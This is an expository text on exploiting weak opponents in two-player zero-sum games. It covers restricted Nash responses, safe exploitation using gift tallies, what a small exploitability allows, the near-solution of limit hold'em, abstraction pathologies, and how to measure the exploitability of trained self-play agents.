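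Kubíček and colleagues tested the refinement on five-card Goofspiel, Leduc poker and a small version of liar's dice, using 25 blueprints from different stages of CFR training and 20 random ones. It never increased exploitability compared with an ordinary solution of the same gadget, and often reduced it, by more than 50% in the best cases. The gains were larger with the resolving gadget, which outperformed max-margin on Leduc poker once both used the refinement.

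Unsafe solving did well when the blueprint was poor, but less well as the blueprint improved. The resolving gadget with proportions from the blueprint did about as well as unsafe solving overall and kept the guarantee. The modified CFR needed more rounds to converge, but stopping it early gave results no worse than the ordinary version's. Kubíček and colleagues also played the methods against each other on larger versions of Goofspiel and liar's dice, and this combination performed consistently well. They have not yet tried it on full-size poker or dark chess, where subgame solving has mattered most.

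## Winnings forgone against weak opponents

Against someone who always plays rock, the equilibrium strategy in rock-paper-scissors earns 0 per game on average, because it wins, draws and loses equally often. Always playing paper would earn 1 per game. The forgone gain is the difference between what a best response wins and what the equilibrium strategy wins, which here is the full 1 per game. The opponent is playing as badly as the game allows but loses nothing on average. This can happen at positions the players reach in every game, so it is a separate problem from the winnings an equilibrium strategy may give back at positions that equilibrium play never reaches.

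### Mistakes that cost the opponent nothing

Let $x^*$ be an equilibrium strategy for player 1, and let $c_j$ be how much more than the value it earns when player 2 uses pure strategy $j$. No $c_j$ is negative, because $x^*$ secures the value. If player 2 mixes with probabilities $y$, player 1 expects

$$x^{*\top}Ay=v+\sum_j y_j\,c_j.$$

Player 1 therefore earns more than the value only when player 2 uses pure strategies that are not best responses to $x^*$. Every pure strategy in the support of an equilibrium strategy for player 2 has $c_j=0$, since two equilibrium strategies earn exactly $v$ against each other. Player 2 therefore loses nothing against $x^*$ by mixing these pure strategies in the wrong proportions. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy uses all three actions, so no strategy loses anything against it.

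If the game has a fourth action, feather, which loses to rock, paper and scissors, the equilibrium is still to play the original three actions equally often. Player 1 then wins an average of 0.3 per game against an opponent who plays feather 30% of the time, even without noticing the habit. If the same opponent plays rock the other 70% of the time, always playing paper would win every game, so player 1 still forgoes 0.7 per game.

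Kuhn poker has both kinds of mistake. *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) calculates how much an equilibrium strategy and a best response each win against several hand-written opponents. The figures are in chips per hand and averaged over the two seats, which makes the game's value 0.

| Opponent | Main habits | Equilibrium strategy wins | Best response wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maniac | Bets the jack at every chance, always calls with the queen | 0 | 0.25 |
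| Nit | Never bluffs, always folds the queen to a bet | 0 | 0.25 |
| Queen bettor | Always bets the queen, folds the king to 40% of bets | 0.166 | 0.217 |
| Folder | Never bets, folds to every bet | 0.144 | 1 |

The maniac and the nit have opposite habits, but neither loses anything to an equilibrium strategy, because each only overdoes something that such a strategy does some of the time. The queen bettor makes blunders, such as folding the king, and the equilibrium strategy wins about three-quarters of what is available. The folder blunders too, but an equilibrium strategy bets too rarely to take full advantage. Even the one that bluffs most often would win only 0.22 chips per hand from the folder, while a player who always bets wins 1.

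### Best responses to a wrong model

The obvious remedy is to model the opponent and play a best response to the model. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, tried this in two-player limit Texas hold'em. They watched seven poker programs play, counted each program's choices in a simplified version of the game, and computed a best response to the resulting frequencies. They measured winnings in millibets (thousandths of a small bet) per hand.

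Against a very weak program called A60, an approximate equilibrium strategy won 93 millibets per hand, and the best response to A60 won 2,170. But the best responses did badly against programs they were not built for. All six that were built for other programs lost to A60.

Even a small error in the model of the opponent reduced winnings substantially. Two of the programs, S1239 and S1399, came from the same equilibrium-finding method and differed only in how long it had run. The best response to S1239 beat it by 106 millibets per hand, while the best response to S1399 beat S1239 by only 75.

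An opponent can also deliberately make the model inaccurate. Someone could play rock for 20 rounds, wait for player 1 to commit to paper, and then switch to scissors. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) separates two requirements for an exploiting player, which must be protected against deceptive opponents and must still profit when its model is somewhat inaccurate. A full best response can fail both requirements.

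### Restricted Nash responses

Johanson and colleagues proposed a compromise called the restricted Nash response. Imagine that a hidden random draw takes place before each game. With probability $p$, the opponent must follow the model, $m$. With probability $1-p$, the opponent may play anything. Player 1 doesn't see the draw. A restricted Nash response is an equilibrium strategy for player 1 in this modified game, which means that it maximises

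$$p\,x^{\top}Am+(1-p)\min_y x^{\top}Ay.$$

At $p=0$ this is an ordinary equilibrium strategy, and at $p=1$ it is a best response to the model. Existing equilibrium solvers can handle the modified game with few changes to the solver. Johanson and colleagues used a form of regret minimisation, and each response took less than a day to compute.

For rock-paper-scissors with the model "always rock", the solution changes at two values of $p$:

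| $p$ | Restricted Nash response | Winnings against rock | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | A third each | 0 | 0 |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Rock 1/3, paper 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Above 2/3 | Always paper | 1 | 1 |

The restricted response in the middle row wins two-thirds as much as the best response, with a third of the exploitability. A simpler compromise is to play the best response with some probability and the equilibrium strategy otherwise. With an exploitability of 1/3, that mixture would win only 1/3 against rock. The restricted response does better because it drops scissors, which loses to rock, and keeps rock as protection against scissors. *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024) illustrates the simpler mixture with matching pennies, where it gives up nothing because, with only two actions, every strategy between the equilibrium and the best response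 is such a mixture.

Johanson and colleagues prove that no strategy with the same or lower exploitability wins more against the model than the restricted response does. Such a strategy would score higher on the first term of the formula and at least as high on the second, so the restricted response would not have been the maximum. By varying $p$, a player can therefore trace a frontier of the best available trade-offs between exploitability and winnings against the model.

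Comparing the restricted response with an ordinary equilibrium strategy $x^*$ also limits the risk. The restricted response $x$ must score at least as well as $x^*$ in the modified game, and rearranging that inequality gives

$$e_1(x)\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\,\big(x^{\top}Am-x^{*\top}Am\big).$$

The fraction is the odds that the model is right. At $p=1/2$, player 1 risks no more per game than the extra amount the response would win if the model were right.

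In the poker experiments, Johanson and colleagues chose $p$ separately for each opponent so that exploitability within the simplified game was about 100 millibets per hand. The table compares the two responses built for A60 with the approximate equilibrium strategy. The last two columns cover all eight programs in the tournament, including A60 and the approximate equilibrium strategy.

| Strategy | Against A60 | Average | Worst result |
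|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate equilibrium | 93 | 56 | 0 |
| Restricted Nash response to A60 | 582 | 78 | −45 |
| Best response to A60 | 2,170 | −142 | −701 |

Against A60, the restricted response won almost three-quarters less than the best response, but its worst result was a loss of 45 instead of 701. This protection is partial, since the restricted response also lost slightly to three other programs that the approximate equilibrium strategy had beaten.

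Programs for larger games cannot solve the whole modified game, so they look a limited number of moves ahead and estimate the rest. Milec, Kovařík and Lisý (2025) point out in *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* that earlier methods assumed perfect play beyond this limit, so they could not exploit later mistakes. Their method lets each player choose from a short list of complete strategies at the limit, but replaces the modelled opponent's list with the model. In tests on poker and battleship, this more than doubled winnings against opponents who made mistakes beyond the limit.

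### Risking only what the opponent has given away

If player 1 keeps using a restricted response with exploitability $\varepsilon$, they could lose $\varepsilon$ per game relative to the value. Some players will want to exploit an opponent without giving up any of the original guarantee.

In *Game Theory-Based Opponent Modeling in Large Imperfect-Information Games*, Ganzfried and Sandholm built a model of the opponent from an equilibrium strategy and the opponent's observed action frequencies, then played a best response to that model. The method had no worst-case guarantee, and they conjectured that no method could exploit an opponent and still guarantee the value of the game. They disproved the conjecture in 2015, as Jeary and Turrini (2023) recount in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*.

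The 2015 result depends on gifts, which are mistakes that give an equilibrium player more than the game's value in expectation. Player 1 can exploit an opponent at no risk when player 1 has at least one equilibrium strategy to which the opponent's strategy is not a best response. Player 1 can then collect gifts by playing that equilibrium strategy, and later risk up to what the gifts were worth.

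The bookkeeping uses a running tally $k_t$, which starts at 0. In each round, player 1 may use any strategy $x_t$ whose exploitability is at most $k_t$. If the opponent then uses pure strategy $j_t$, the tally becomes

$$k_{t+1}=k_t+x_t^{\top}Ae_{j_t}-v.$$

The tally cannot fall below zero, because a strategy's worst result is the value minus its exploitability. Adding up the changes over $T$ rounds shows that player 1's total expected payoff is $Tv$ plus the final tally, so it is at least $Tv$ whatever the opponent does.

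In the version of rock-paper-scissors with feather, suppose player 1 models the opponent as always playing rock, but the opponent is a deceiver. The best response to that model is paper, which has an exploitability of 1, so player 1 needs a tally of at least 1 before playing it.

| Round | Tally before | Player 1 uses | Opponent plays | Player 1's expected payoff | Tally after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
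| 1 | 0 | Equilibrium strategy | Rock | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | Equilibrium strategy | Feather | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | Paper | Rock | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | Paper | Scissors | −1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | Paper | Scissors | −1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | Equilibrium strategy | Scissors | 0 | 0 |

Over the six rounds, player 1 expects a total of 0, which is what the equilibrium strategy guarantees. If the opponent had kept playing rock, player 1 would have won every round from the second onwards.

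The tally has to count expected payoffs rather than actual winnings. Suppose player 1 wins the first round of ordinary rock-paper-scissors by luck, then risks that point by playing paper in the second. An opponent who knows this plays scissors after losing the first round. Player 1 expects 0 from the first round and has a one-in-three chance of losing a point in the second, for an expected total of −1/3.

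If the opponent gives no gifts, the tally stays at zero and player 1 has nothing to risk safely. In matching pennies, player 1 therefore cannot safely exploit someone who shows heads 70% of the time, even once the habit is obvious. The method also cannot exploit the maniac or the nit in Kuhn poker, because every action they take is a best response to all of player 1's equilibrium strategies. An equilibrium player forgoes a quarter of a chip per hand against each of them and can win it only by accepting some risk.

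An earlier scheme by McCracken and Bowling accepts a little of that risk. It uses a similar tally but adds a small allowance each round, such as $\beta/t$ in round $t$. The average allowance per round shrinks to zero, so the player secures the value in the long run. Jeary and Turrini's main objection is that the player can still end up below the value over any fixed number of rounds.

In poker, player 1 sees only what the opponent did in one hand and has to guess what the opponent would have done with other cards. The version of the method that Jeary and Turrini describe assumes the opponent was otherwise playing a best response, so it can miss gifts but won't count any that the opponent did not give.

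All of this requires an exact equilibrium strategy, which nobody has for the largest games. Jeary and Turrini replace the value in the tally with the worst-case payoff of the approximate strategy the player starts from. The player's expected payoff is then at least that worst case. This makes the method usable, but "gift" now has a weaker meaning, because an opponent adds to the tally simply by failing to attack the approximate strategy's flaws.

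### Three exploiting agents from 2026

*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) combines restricted responses with a worst-case calculation before every change of strategy. The agent starts with an approximate equilibrium strategy in Leduc poker and counts the opponent's actions in 12 types of situation. From these counts, it computes confidence intervals for the action frequencies that remain valid however often it checks them. If an interval lies more than 10 percentage points from the equilibrium frequency, the agent adds the smallest deviation the interval allows to its model of the opponent.

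The agent then solves for restricted responses to the model at different values of $p$. It calculates each response's exact exploitability and plays a response only if its exploitability is within a fixed budget, which was 0.15 chips per hand in the main experiment. This check doesn't use the model, so a bad model can make the agent miss winnings but can't push its expected loss past the budget.

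Li and Huang tested the agent against 24 scripted opponents for 800 hands each, with ten runs per opponent. Gains are measured over the last fifth of the hands, in chips per hand above the game's value.

| Method | Average gain | Highest exploitability of any strategy played |
|---|---|---|
| Binary gate | 0.034 | Not calculated |
| Li and Huang's agent | 0.209 | 0.150 |
| Half best response, half equilibrium | 0.227 | 2.04 |
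| Best response to the true strategy | 1.169 | 6.11 |

The binary gate plays the equilibrium strategy, occasionally tests a suspected weakness, and switches to a full best response only when its winnings confirm the weakness. Li and Huang's agent gained 6.2 times as much as the gate, but only 18% of what perfect knowledge of the opponent would have allowed. The half-and-half mixture gained slightly more than Li and Huang's agent with the same kind of model, but its exploitability reached almost 14 times the budget.

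When Li and Huang gave the solver an exact model, the trade-off between gain and exploitability was as favourable as in Johanson and colleagues' experiments. A restricted response with $p=0.5$ captured 46% of the best response's gain, with 6% of its exploitability, against an opponent who called far too often. Almost no gain was available within the budget when the opponent's mistakes were milder.

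They also tested opponents who feign weakness. One played badly until the agent began to exploit it, then switched to a best response. The agent lost an average of 0.009 chips per hand over the match, compared with 1.25 for the same system without a budget.

Li and Huang prove that the expected loss relative to the value is at most the budget in each hand, even if the opponent knows the agent's strategy. This follows directly from the definition of exploitability. Their implementation compares candidates with an approximate value, so any error in that value adds to the possible loss. The guarantee is also weaker than the one from tracking gifts, because the agent's expected loss can be as large as the budget in every hand. In Leduc poker, a budget of 0.15 chips is nearly twice the first player's disadvantage of about 0.086 chips per hand. The check also requires searching the whole game tree,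 which is possible only in small games.

AlphaExploitem has no such check. Murgoci and colleagues built it around a transformer, a type of neural network, that reads a record of all previous hands against the current opponent. They trained it against strong and weak past versions of itself and a set of hand-written weak players. In Leduc poker, it won an average of 1.10 big blinds (a standard unit of betting) per hand against those hand-written players. An equilibrium strategy won 0.41, and a best response to each player would have averaged about 1.5. When the researchers hid the previous hands, AlphaExploitem's winnings fell to 0.54, so about half came from adapting. It won 1.16 against weak players it had never met in training, slightly more than the 1.10 it won against those it had trained with.

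*StratFormer* (Caen, Winands and Soemers, 2026) also trains a transformer on the opponent's past behaviour. The transformer first learns to predict the opponent's actions while playing an equilibrium strategy, then learns to move towards best responses, moving further against more exploitable opponents. Across 12 weak opponents in Leduc poker, it gained an average of 0.106 big blinds per hand over the equilibrium strategy. Almost two-thirds of the total gain came from one opponent who raised wildly. Without that opponent, the average gain is about 0.04.

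Neither AlphaExploitem nor StratFormer has a proved bound on its losses. The researchers measured safety by playing each agent against an equilibrium strategy. AlphaExploitem came close to breaking even in Leduc poker, and StratFormer did 0.05 big blinds per hand worse than the equilibrium strategy did on the same deals. But this is a weak test, because an agent can play the right actions in the wrong proportions without losing to an equilibrium strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, always playing paper breaks even against the equilibrium strategy but is as exploitable as a strategy can be. A much better test would be to train or compute an opponent to beat each agent. Caen and colleagues leave formal guarantees and opponents who change strategy during a match to future work.

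### The case for not adapting

There are two good practical reasons to keep to the equilibrium strategy even against a weak opponent. The first is that evidence accumulates slowly. Johanson and colleagues typically used 5 million hands to build each opponent model, although 1 million gave reasonable results. They also note that a player who is 10 millibets per hand stronger than another needs more than a million hands to be 95% certain of finishing ahead.

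Li and Huang's agent needs far fewer hands because it looks only for large deviations in broad types of situation, but it still misses a lot. Detecting that an opponent does something 28% of the time instead of 10% takes roughly a thousand observations, and 800 hands provide between 40 and 155 observations of each type of situation. Among 12 opponents who made small mistakes spread over many decisions, the agent found something to exploit in one after 800 hands, five after 2,400 and seven after 5,000.

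An agent can also miss large mistakes that occur only in rare situations. In a bigger version of Leduc poker, Li and Huang tested an agent against three opponents who would each lose at least 1.3 chips per hand to a best response. The agent gained nothing from any of them in 800 hands because the situations where they blundered were too rare.

The other argument is that exploiting strong opponents gains little. Li and Huang tested their agent at liar's dice, a bluffing game, against 12 opponents from training runs of different lengths. A best response could win 0.48 per game from the least trained opponent, but only 0.03 from the most trained. The agent gained an average of 0.0065. An agent that adapts too readily can even do worse than if it had not adapted. Against a player who called slightly too often, StratFormer did 0.171 big blinds per hand worse than the equilibrium strategy it started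 from.

Ganzfried (2025) judges in *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* that opponent modelling has so far been of quite limited use in games with hidden information. Newer agents do better, but mostly in tiny games against opponents who never adapt.

Ellsberg's complaint that minimax play is too defensive still applies in a long match against a weak and predictable opponent. A player can also prepare responses in advance, so that it needs less evidence about its opponent. Johanson and colleagues gave a program four restricted responses, each built for a different opponent, and let it choose among them based on its results. In matches of only 1,000 hands, it won more than the approximate equilibrium strategy did against two programs that none of the responses had been built for. When given four full best responses instead, the program did poorly against both.

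## What a small exploitability still permits

Outside small games, players have to use strategies whose exploitability is some small positive number, $\varepsilon$. A developer can't determine from $\varepsilon$ alone where the strategy's mistakes are or how large each one is, and in the largest games nobody can calculate $\varepsilon$ exactly.

### Large blunders in rare positions

Take an equilibrium strategy $x^*$ and change it at one information set, so that the new strategy $x'$ earns up to $L$ less from there on, whatever the opponent does. Suppose also that no opponent can bring about that information set with probability above $r$. The two strategies play identically in every game that doesn't reach it, so for every opponent strategy $y$,

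$$x'^{\top}Ay\;\ge\;x^{*\top}Ay-rL\;\ge\;v-rL.$$

The blunder therefore adds at most $rL$ to the exploitability, and a strategy with exploitability $\varepsilon$ can contain blunders as large as $\varepsilon/r$.

Two people play matching pennies for one penny a round, except that a random draw raises the stake to ten pennies in one round out of 1,000. Both know the stake before they choose. Player 1 flips a fair coin in the ordinary rounds but always shows heads when the stake is ten. An opponent who fully exploits this wins all ten pennies in those rounds, so the exploitability is $10/1000=0.01$. Playing ordinary matching pennies with a coin that lands heads 50.5% of the time has the same exploitability. In a game that pays 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, a blunder can lower the payoff by at most 2, by turning a certain win into a certain loss. An exploitability of 0.002 is consistent with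 making that blunder every time in a situation that arises once in 1,000 games.

The probability $r$ is the highest with which any opponent can reach the position, and it may be far above the position's frequency in training. Chance and the player's own earlier choices can both keep a position rare. If those choices rule it out, $r$ is zero and the blunder can be any size. But if only the opponent's habits have kept the game away from a position, a new opponent may be able to reach it every time. In that case $r$ is 1 and the player loses the full amount of the blunder.

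A strategy with low exploitability can also be far from any equilibrium strategy. In matching pennies played for a thousandth of a penny, always showing heads has an exploitability of only 0.001 pennies, but it is as far as possible from the equilibrium strategy of showing heads half the time. A strategy very close to an equilibrium strategy, however, must have low exploitability, because shifting a total probability of $d$ between complete plans changes the expected payoff by at most $d$ times the range of payoffs.

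### An average over many games

An opponent who knows a strategy's weakness can exploit it in every game. If the strategy's exploitability is $\varepsilon$, its expected loss over $N$ games, relative to the value of the game, is up to $N\varepsilon$. An exploitability of 0.001 can therefore mean a loss of 1,000 over a million games. The effect of luck on the total grows only in proportion to $\sqrt N$, so the loss outweighs it in a long enough match.

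Both the value and $\varepsilon$ are averages over chance, so even an exact equilibrium strategy can do badly on some deals. In Kuhn poker, a player 1 who uses the equilibrium strategy that never bets first loses one chip every time they hold the jack, which is one hand in three. Their average loss against a perfect opponent is only 1/18 of a chip because the other cards together offset most of that loss.

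### Limit hold'em and a lifetime of play

In 2015, Bowling, Burch and colleagues reported in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* that they had essentially solved two-player limit Texas hold'em, the smallest form of poker that people play competitively. The game has about $3.2\times10^{14}$ information sets, or $1.4\times10^{13}$ after merging those that differ only by swapping suits. They ran CFR+ for 1,579 iterations over 68.5 days on a cluster of 200 computers.

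The result has an exploitability of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand, which is its average loss to a worst-case opponent when the players alternate seats. Its strategy for the dealer's seat wins at least 87.7 thousandths per hand on average, and its strategy for the other seat holds the dealer to at most 89.7. The value of the game lies between these two figures. Their difference, about 2, is the duality gap, and the exploitability is half of that. *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, 2011) had reported the exploitability of several programs from the 2010 computer poker competition, and the least exploitable of them could lose 135 thousandths per hand.

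The convergence theorem for CFR+ applies to the average strategy, but Bowling and colleagues kept the final strategy because the average they computed was more exploitable. The figure of 0.986 therefore comes from a direct calculation of the best response, not from the theorem.

They call the game "essentially" solved because a human lifetime of play would not be enough to tell the strategy from an exact solution. They imagine a worst-case opponent who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, or about 61 million hands. The result of one hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds. At 95% confidence, the smallest average loss that this opponent could detect is

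$$\frac{1.64\times5}{\sqrt{200\times12\times365\times70}}\approx0.00105$$

big blinds per hand, slightly more than the strategy's exploitability.

A loss can meet this criterion and still be large, because the criterion only compares it with the noise in the results. Over the whole 70 years, the worst-case opponent would win about 60,000 big blinds on average. If the big blind were \$2, that would be \$120,000, or about \$1,700 a year. The standard deviation from luck over the same period is about 39,000 big blinds, so the strategy has roughly a 6% chance of finishing ahead.

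A human would need a lifetime to play 61 million hands, but a program playing 1,000 hands a second would need 17 hours. Better statistical methods would reduce the number of hands needed, because much of the noise comes from the luck of the deal. *AV-AIVAT* (2026) presents a method for evaluating players in games with hidden information using a 74th of the usual resources. If that meant a 74th of the hands, about a year of human play would be enough to detect the opponent's advantage.

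The criterion also doesn't limit mistakes with particular cards. A player is dealt a pair of aces once in 221 hands on average, so an exploitability of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand would allow an average loss of up to 0.22 big blinds each time. For one exact pair of cards with one exact set of three shared cards, $\varepsilon/r$ is over 25,000 big blinds. A player can lose at most 24 big blinds in a hand, so even the worst possible play there is within the bound. There is no evidence that the strategy plays so badly.

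Bowling and colleagues also draw lessons about good play from the strategy. Some human players like to open with a call instead of a raise when they are the dealer, but the strategy does so only 0.06% of the time. Its low exploitability shows that a dealer loses very little by almost never opening with a call. It doesn't show that calling is a mistake, since another strategy might call more often and be just as hard to exploit.

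### Too few iterations or samples

The limit hold'em strategy is inexact only because training stopped after a finite number of iterations and the stored numbers were rounded. At the proved rate of $t^{-1/2}$, halving the exploitability would take four times as long, or about nine months, though CFR+ usually converges faster than this bound.

Each of those iterations covered every possible deal. Most programs for large games sample deals instead, which adds noise. If payoffs have a standard deviation of 5 big blinds per hand, it takes about 250,000 hands to estimate an action's average payoff with a standard error of 0.01 big blinds. A position that comes up once in 1,000 games gets a thousandth of the samples, so its estimates are about 32 times as noisy. Sampling errors therefore tend to be largest in rare positions, where they may add little to the exploitability.

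### Merged positions

Developers often shrink a game before solving it, which is called abstraction. *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) distinguishes lossless from lossy abstraction. Lossless abstraction merges only strategically equivalent situations, such as hands with swapped suits, while lossy abstraction also merges similar ones. Lossless abstraction adds no exploitability, but it rarely makes a game small enough to solve.

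With lossy abstraction, an exact equilibrium of the small game can be highly exploitable in the full game. *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games* (Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues, 2009) showed that making an abstraction finer can make the resulting strategy worse. Its experiments used Leduc poker, where each player has a private card from a deck of two jacks, two queens and two kings, and a shared card appears later. In these abstractions, a player sees only whether the shared card pairs the private one. The table gives the exploitability of player 1's strategy in the full game, in thousandths of a small bet per hand.

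| What player 1 can tell apart | What player 2 can tell apart | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| King from the other two cards | King from the other two cards | 272.2 |
| All three private cards | All three private cards | 359.9 |
| Everything | All three private cards | 491.0 |
| No private cards | Everything | 219.3 |
| All three private cards | Everything | 55.2 |

Letting both players tell jacks from queens made player 1's strategy about a third more exploitable. Even the least exploitable equilibrium of this finer game had an exploitability of 357.7, so the increase was not just due to the solver finding a bad equilibrium. Adding bet sizes had a similar effect in a no-limit version. When both players could bet only all their chips, the exploitability was 238.0, and adding a pot-sized bet raised it to 373.3.

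Waugh and colleagues explain how this happens with a small matrix game:

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 7 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| **B** | 7 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

In the full game, player 1's equilibrium strategy plays B with probability 8/9 and guarantees an expected payoff of at least 5.33. Suppose training leaves out some of player 2's actions.

| Player 2's actions in training | Player 1's probability of B | Player 1's worst case in the full game |
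|---|---|---|
| a, b | Anywhere from 5/8 to 1 | 3.75 to 5.33 |
| a, b, c | 6/11 | 3.27 |
| a, b, c, d | 8/9 | 5.33 |

Action c does well against B, so adding it to player 2's abstraction moves player 1 towards A. But d does even better against A than c does against B. The finer abstraction still leaves out d, so player 1 never meets it in training and doesn't learn that A is the worse strategy.

Giving player 1 more actions in training can also lower the payoff it guarantees in the full game. If training allows player 1 only B and player 2 only c, player 1 plays B, which guarantees 5 in the full game. If training also allows A, player 1 switches to A because it wins 8 against c, but A gets 0 against d in the full game.

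Waugh and colleagues prove that refining player 1's abstraction can't make its strategy more exploitable if player 2 keeps every action and all the information of the full game. Player 1 is then maximising its worst-case payoff in the full game, and a larger choice of strategies can't reduce that maximum. In Leduc poker, they trained one player against an unrestricted opponent, though the player learned nothing about its private card until the shared card appeared. It was less than half as exploitable as a player with full information who trained against a restricted opponent. But a game with even one unrestricted player is usually too large to solve.

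These problems may be less common in bigger games. In limit hold'em, Johanson and colleagues tried four methods of abstraction at various sizes, and with all four, exploitability fell as the abstraction grew. But solving an abstraction more exactly didn't always help. As training continued, exploitability in the full game fell quickly and then slowly rose, even though it was still falling within the abstraction. They compare this to overfitting, in which a program keeps improving on its training data while getting worse on new data.

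They also found that training with slightly wrong payoffs could lower exploitability. A strategy trained as if winners received 7% extra had an exploitability of 227 thousandths of a big blind in the real game, compared with 235 for one trained with the correct payoffs. They suggest that the change may hide some of the errors caused by abstraction, but this is only a guess.

### Neural networks and search during play

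A neural network doesn't store a separate strategy for each position, so training on common positions can change its behaviour in rare ones. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, found an example in a Go program they had trained by self-play in the style of AlphaZero. An opponent trained against it learned to keep playing until the board was almost full. The program then passed, ending and losing the game, although its network had predicted a certain win.

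Their best guess is that the program had seen such boards only at the start of its training and had since forgotten that passing there loses. Longer search sometimes revealed that the position was bad, but the program still passed because the network was so confident. The mistake depended on computer scoring, since human players would have removed the dead stones and given the program the win. Even so, it shows that the frequency of a position in self-play is a poor guide to $r$, because the opponent could deliberately create these boards even though they were rare in training.

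Unsafe solving during play, which assumes that the opponent has followed the blueprint so far, is another source of error. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) illustrates this with a game called Coin Toss. Player 1 sees the result of a fair coin toss, then either sells the coin or lets player 2 guess the result. Selling gains player 1 \$0.50 for heads and loses \$0.50 for tails. If player 2 guesses, player 1 loses \$1 when the guess is right and wins \$1 when it is wrong. The value of the game is 0, and player 2 secures it by guessing heads a quarter of the time.

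Suppose player 2's program assumes that player 1 keeps the coin three-quarters of the time with heads and half the time with tails. A kept coin is then heads with probability 0.6, so the search finds that always guessing heads is best. Player 1 can respond by selling every head for \$0.50 and keeping every tail to win \$1, for an average of \$0.75. Under its blueprint, player 2 would have guessed heads half the time, tails a quarter of the time and otherwise forfeited \$1, losing only \$0.50 on average. The search therefore made player 2 more exploitable.

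Gadget games avoid this assumption, but their guarantee requires exact payoffs for the opponent's option to stop, and large programs don't have these. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* uses a neural network's estimates instead and samples the positions to search. In small games, this improved weak strategies considerably, but sampling noise made strong ones very slightly worse.

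### Exact and learned best responses

To calculate exploitability exactly, a program fixes the strategy and works backwards from the end of the game. At each of the opponent's information sets, it weights the possible positions by their probability under the fixed strategy and chance, then picks the opponent's best action. Every position can affect the answer, so the calculation must account for the whole game. Limit hold'em has about $9\times10^{17}$ positions, which would take ten years to examine at three billion a second.

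Johanson and colleagues reduced this to about a day on 72 processors without losing accuracy. Their main idea was to go through the public betting and shared cards once, handling all of a player's possible hands (up to 1,326) together. They also merged equivalent suits, compared hands more efficiently and divided the work into 24,570 independent parts. The method is still impractical for no-limit hold'em, which has around $10^{160}$ decision points.

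If a program trains with a learned model of the game, as in *NashDreamer*, the exploitability calculation still has to use the game's true rules. Otherwise, it could miss the model's errors.

In games too large for an exact calculation, researchers have only the lower bound from a trained opponent. If that opponent plays $\hat y$, then

$$v-x^{\top}A\hat y\;\le\;v-\min_y x^{\top}Ay=e_1(x),$$

with equality only if $\hat y$ is a best response. Researchers also have to estimate the opponent's average winnings from a finite number of games, which adds statistical error.

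Timbers and colleagues tested how much of the duality gap learned opponents miss in games where its exact size was known. In Leduc poker, their neural-network opponent found 86% of the gap for a player who acts at random and 93% for one trained by a standard reinforcement-learning method. They also compared this opponent with local best response, a poker test that estimates the probability of each hidden hand and picks the action that would be best if neither player bet again. In a simplified no-limit hold'em, the learned opponent found 99% of the gap for random play but only 69% for a player who always calls. Local best response found 65% and 99%, respectively. Each figure is a lower bound, so a developer who runs both tests should use the higher one.

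Learned tests can also be slow. For Leduc poker, Timbers and colleagues' exact calculation took 30 millionths of a second, while their learned test took 150 seconds. In *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians for games* (2026), training a strategy for a game with several turns took under four hours, but estimating its exploitability took up to 12.

A learner's failure to exploit a program is only weak evidence that the program can't be exploited. In chess, Timbers and colleagues' learner could exploit an early version of their program but none of the later ones. They suspect that the learner never won a game against the later versions and so had nothing to learn from. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar decline in exploitation for Solly, a program that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker. In a three-player version of the game, trained opponents won about 1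 unit per round against an early Solly and about 0.25 against later ones. The later versions may have made fewer mistakes, or their mistakes may have been harder for this kind of learner to find.

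## How exploitable trained self-play agents are

A proof that an exact algorithm converges is only weak evidence about what a neural network will learn, so researchers have to measure the trained agent's exploitability. Rudolph and colleagues computed it exactly for five games large enough that a network has to generalise. Go is far too large for an exact calculation, but opponents trained against a frozen Go program have beaten it in most of their games. The main results for the best recent agents in Stratego and Generals.io are wins against people, which don't measure exploitability.

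In this section, exploitability means half the duality gap. A win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, so the maximum exploitability is 1.

### Deep versions of the three methods

Four of Rudolph and colleagues' five games are played on a nine-cell board: two versions of phantom tic-tac-toe and two of dark Hex. In dark Hex, one player tries to connect the top and bottom of the board, the other tries to connect the sides, and neither sees the other's stones. A player who tries an occupied cell picks another in the classical version of each game, but loses the turn in the abrupt version. The fifth game is liar's dice with two five-sided dice per player.

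They trained agents with seven algorithms. Three of these adapt the older methods with convergence proofs to neural networks:

- **Neural fictitious self-play (NFSP)** trains two networks per player. One learns a best response by reinforcement learning, and the other learns to imitate the best responses produced so far, which approximates the average strategy in fictitious play. By default, the player uses the best-response network 10% of the time and the average network otherwise.
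- **Policy-space response oracles (PSRO)** is the learned form of double oracle.
- **ESCHER** is a form of counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR). Earlier sampled versions divided each result by the probability of having sampled it, which makes the estimates very noisy when that probability is small. ESCHER avoids the division by training a network to predict the value of each position.

Another three are generic policy-gradient methods: PPO, its variant PPG, and magnetic mirror descent. In each, a single network plays itself and raises the probability of actions that did better than its average. A bonus for randomness keeps the network from settling on one action too early, and another term or rule limits how much each update can change it. The seventh algorithm is regularised Nash dynamics (R-NaD), which pulls each player towards a reference strategy.

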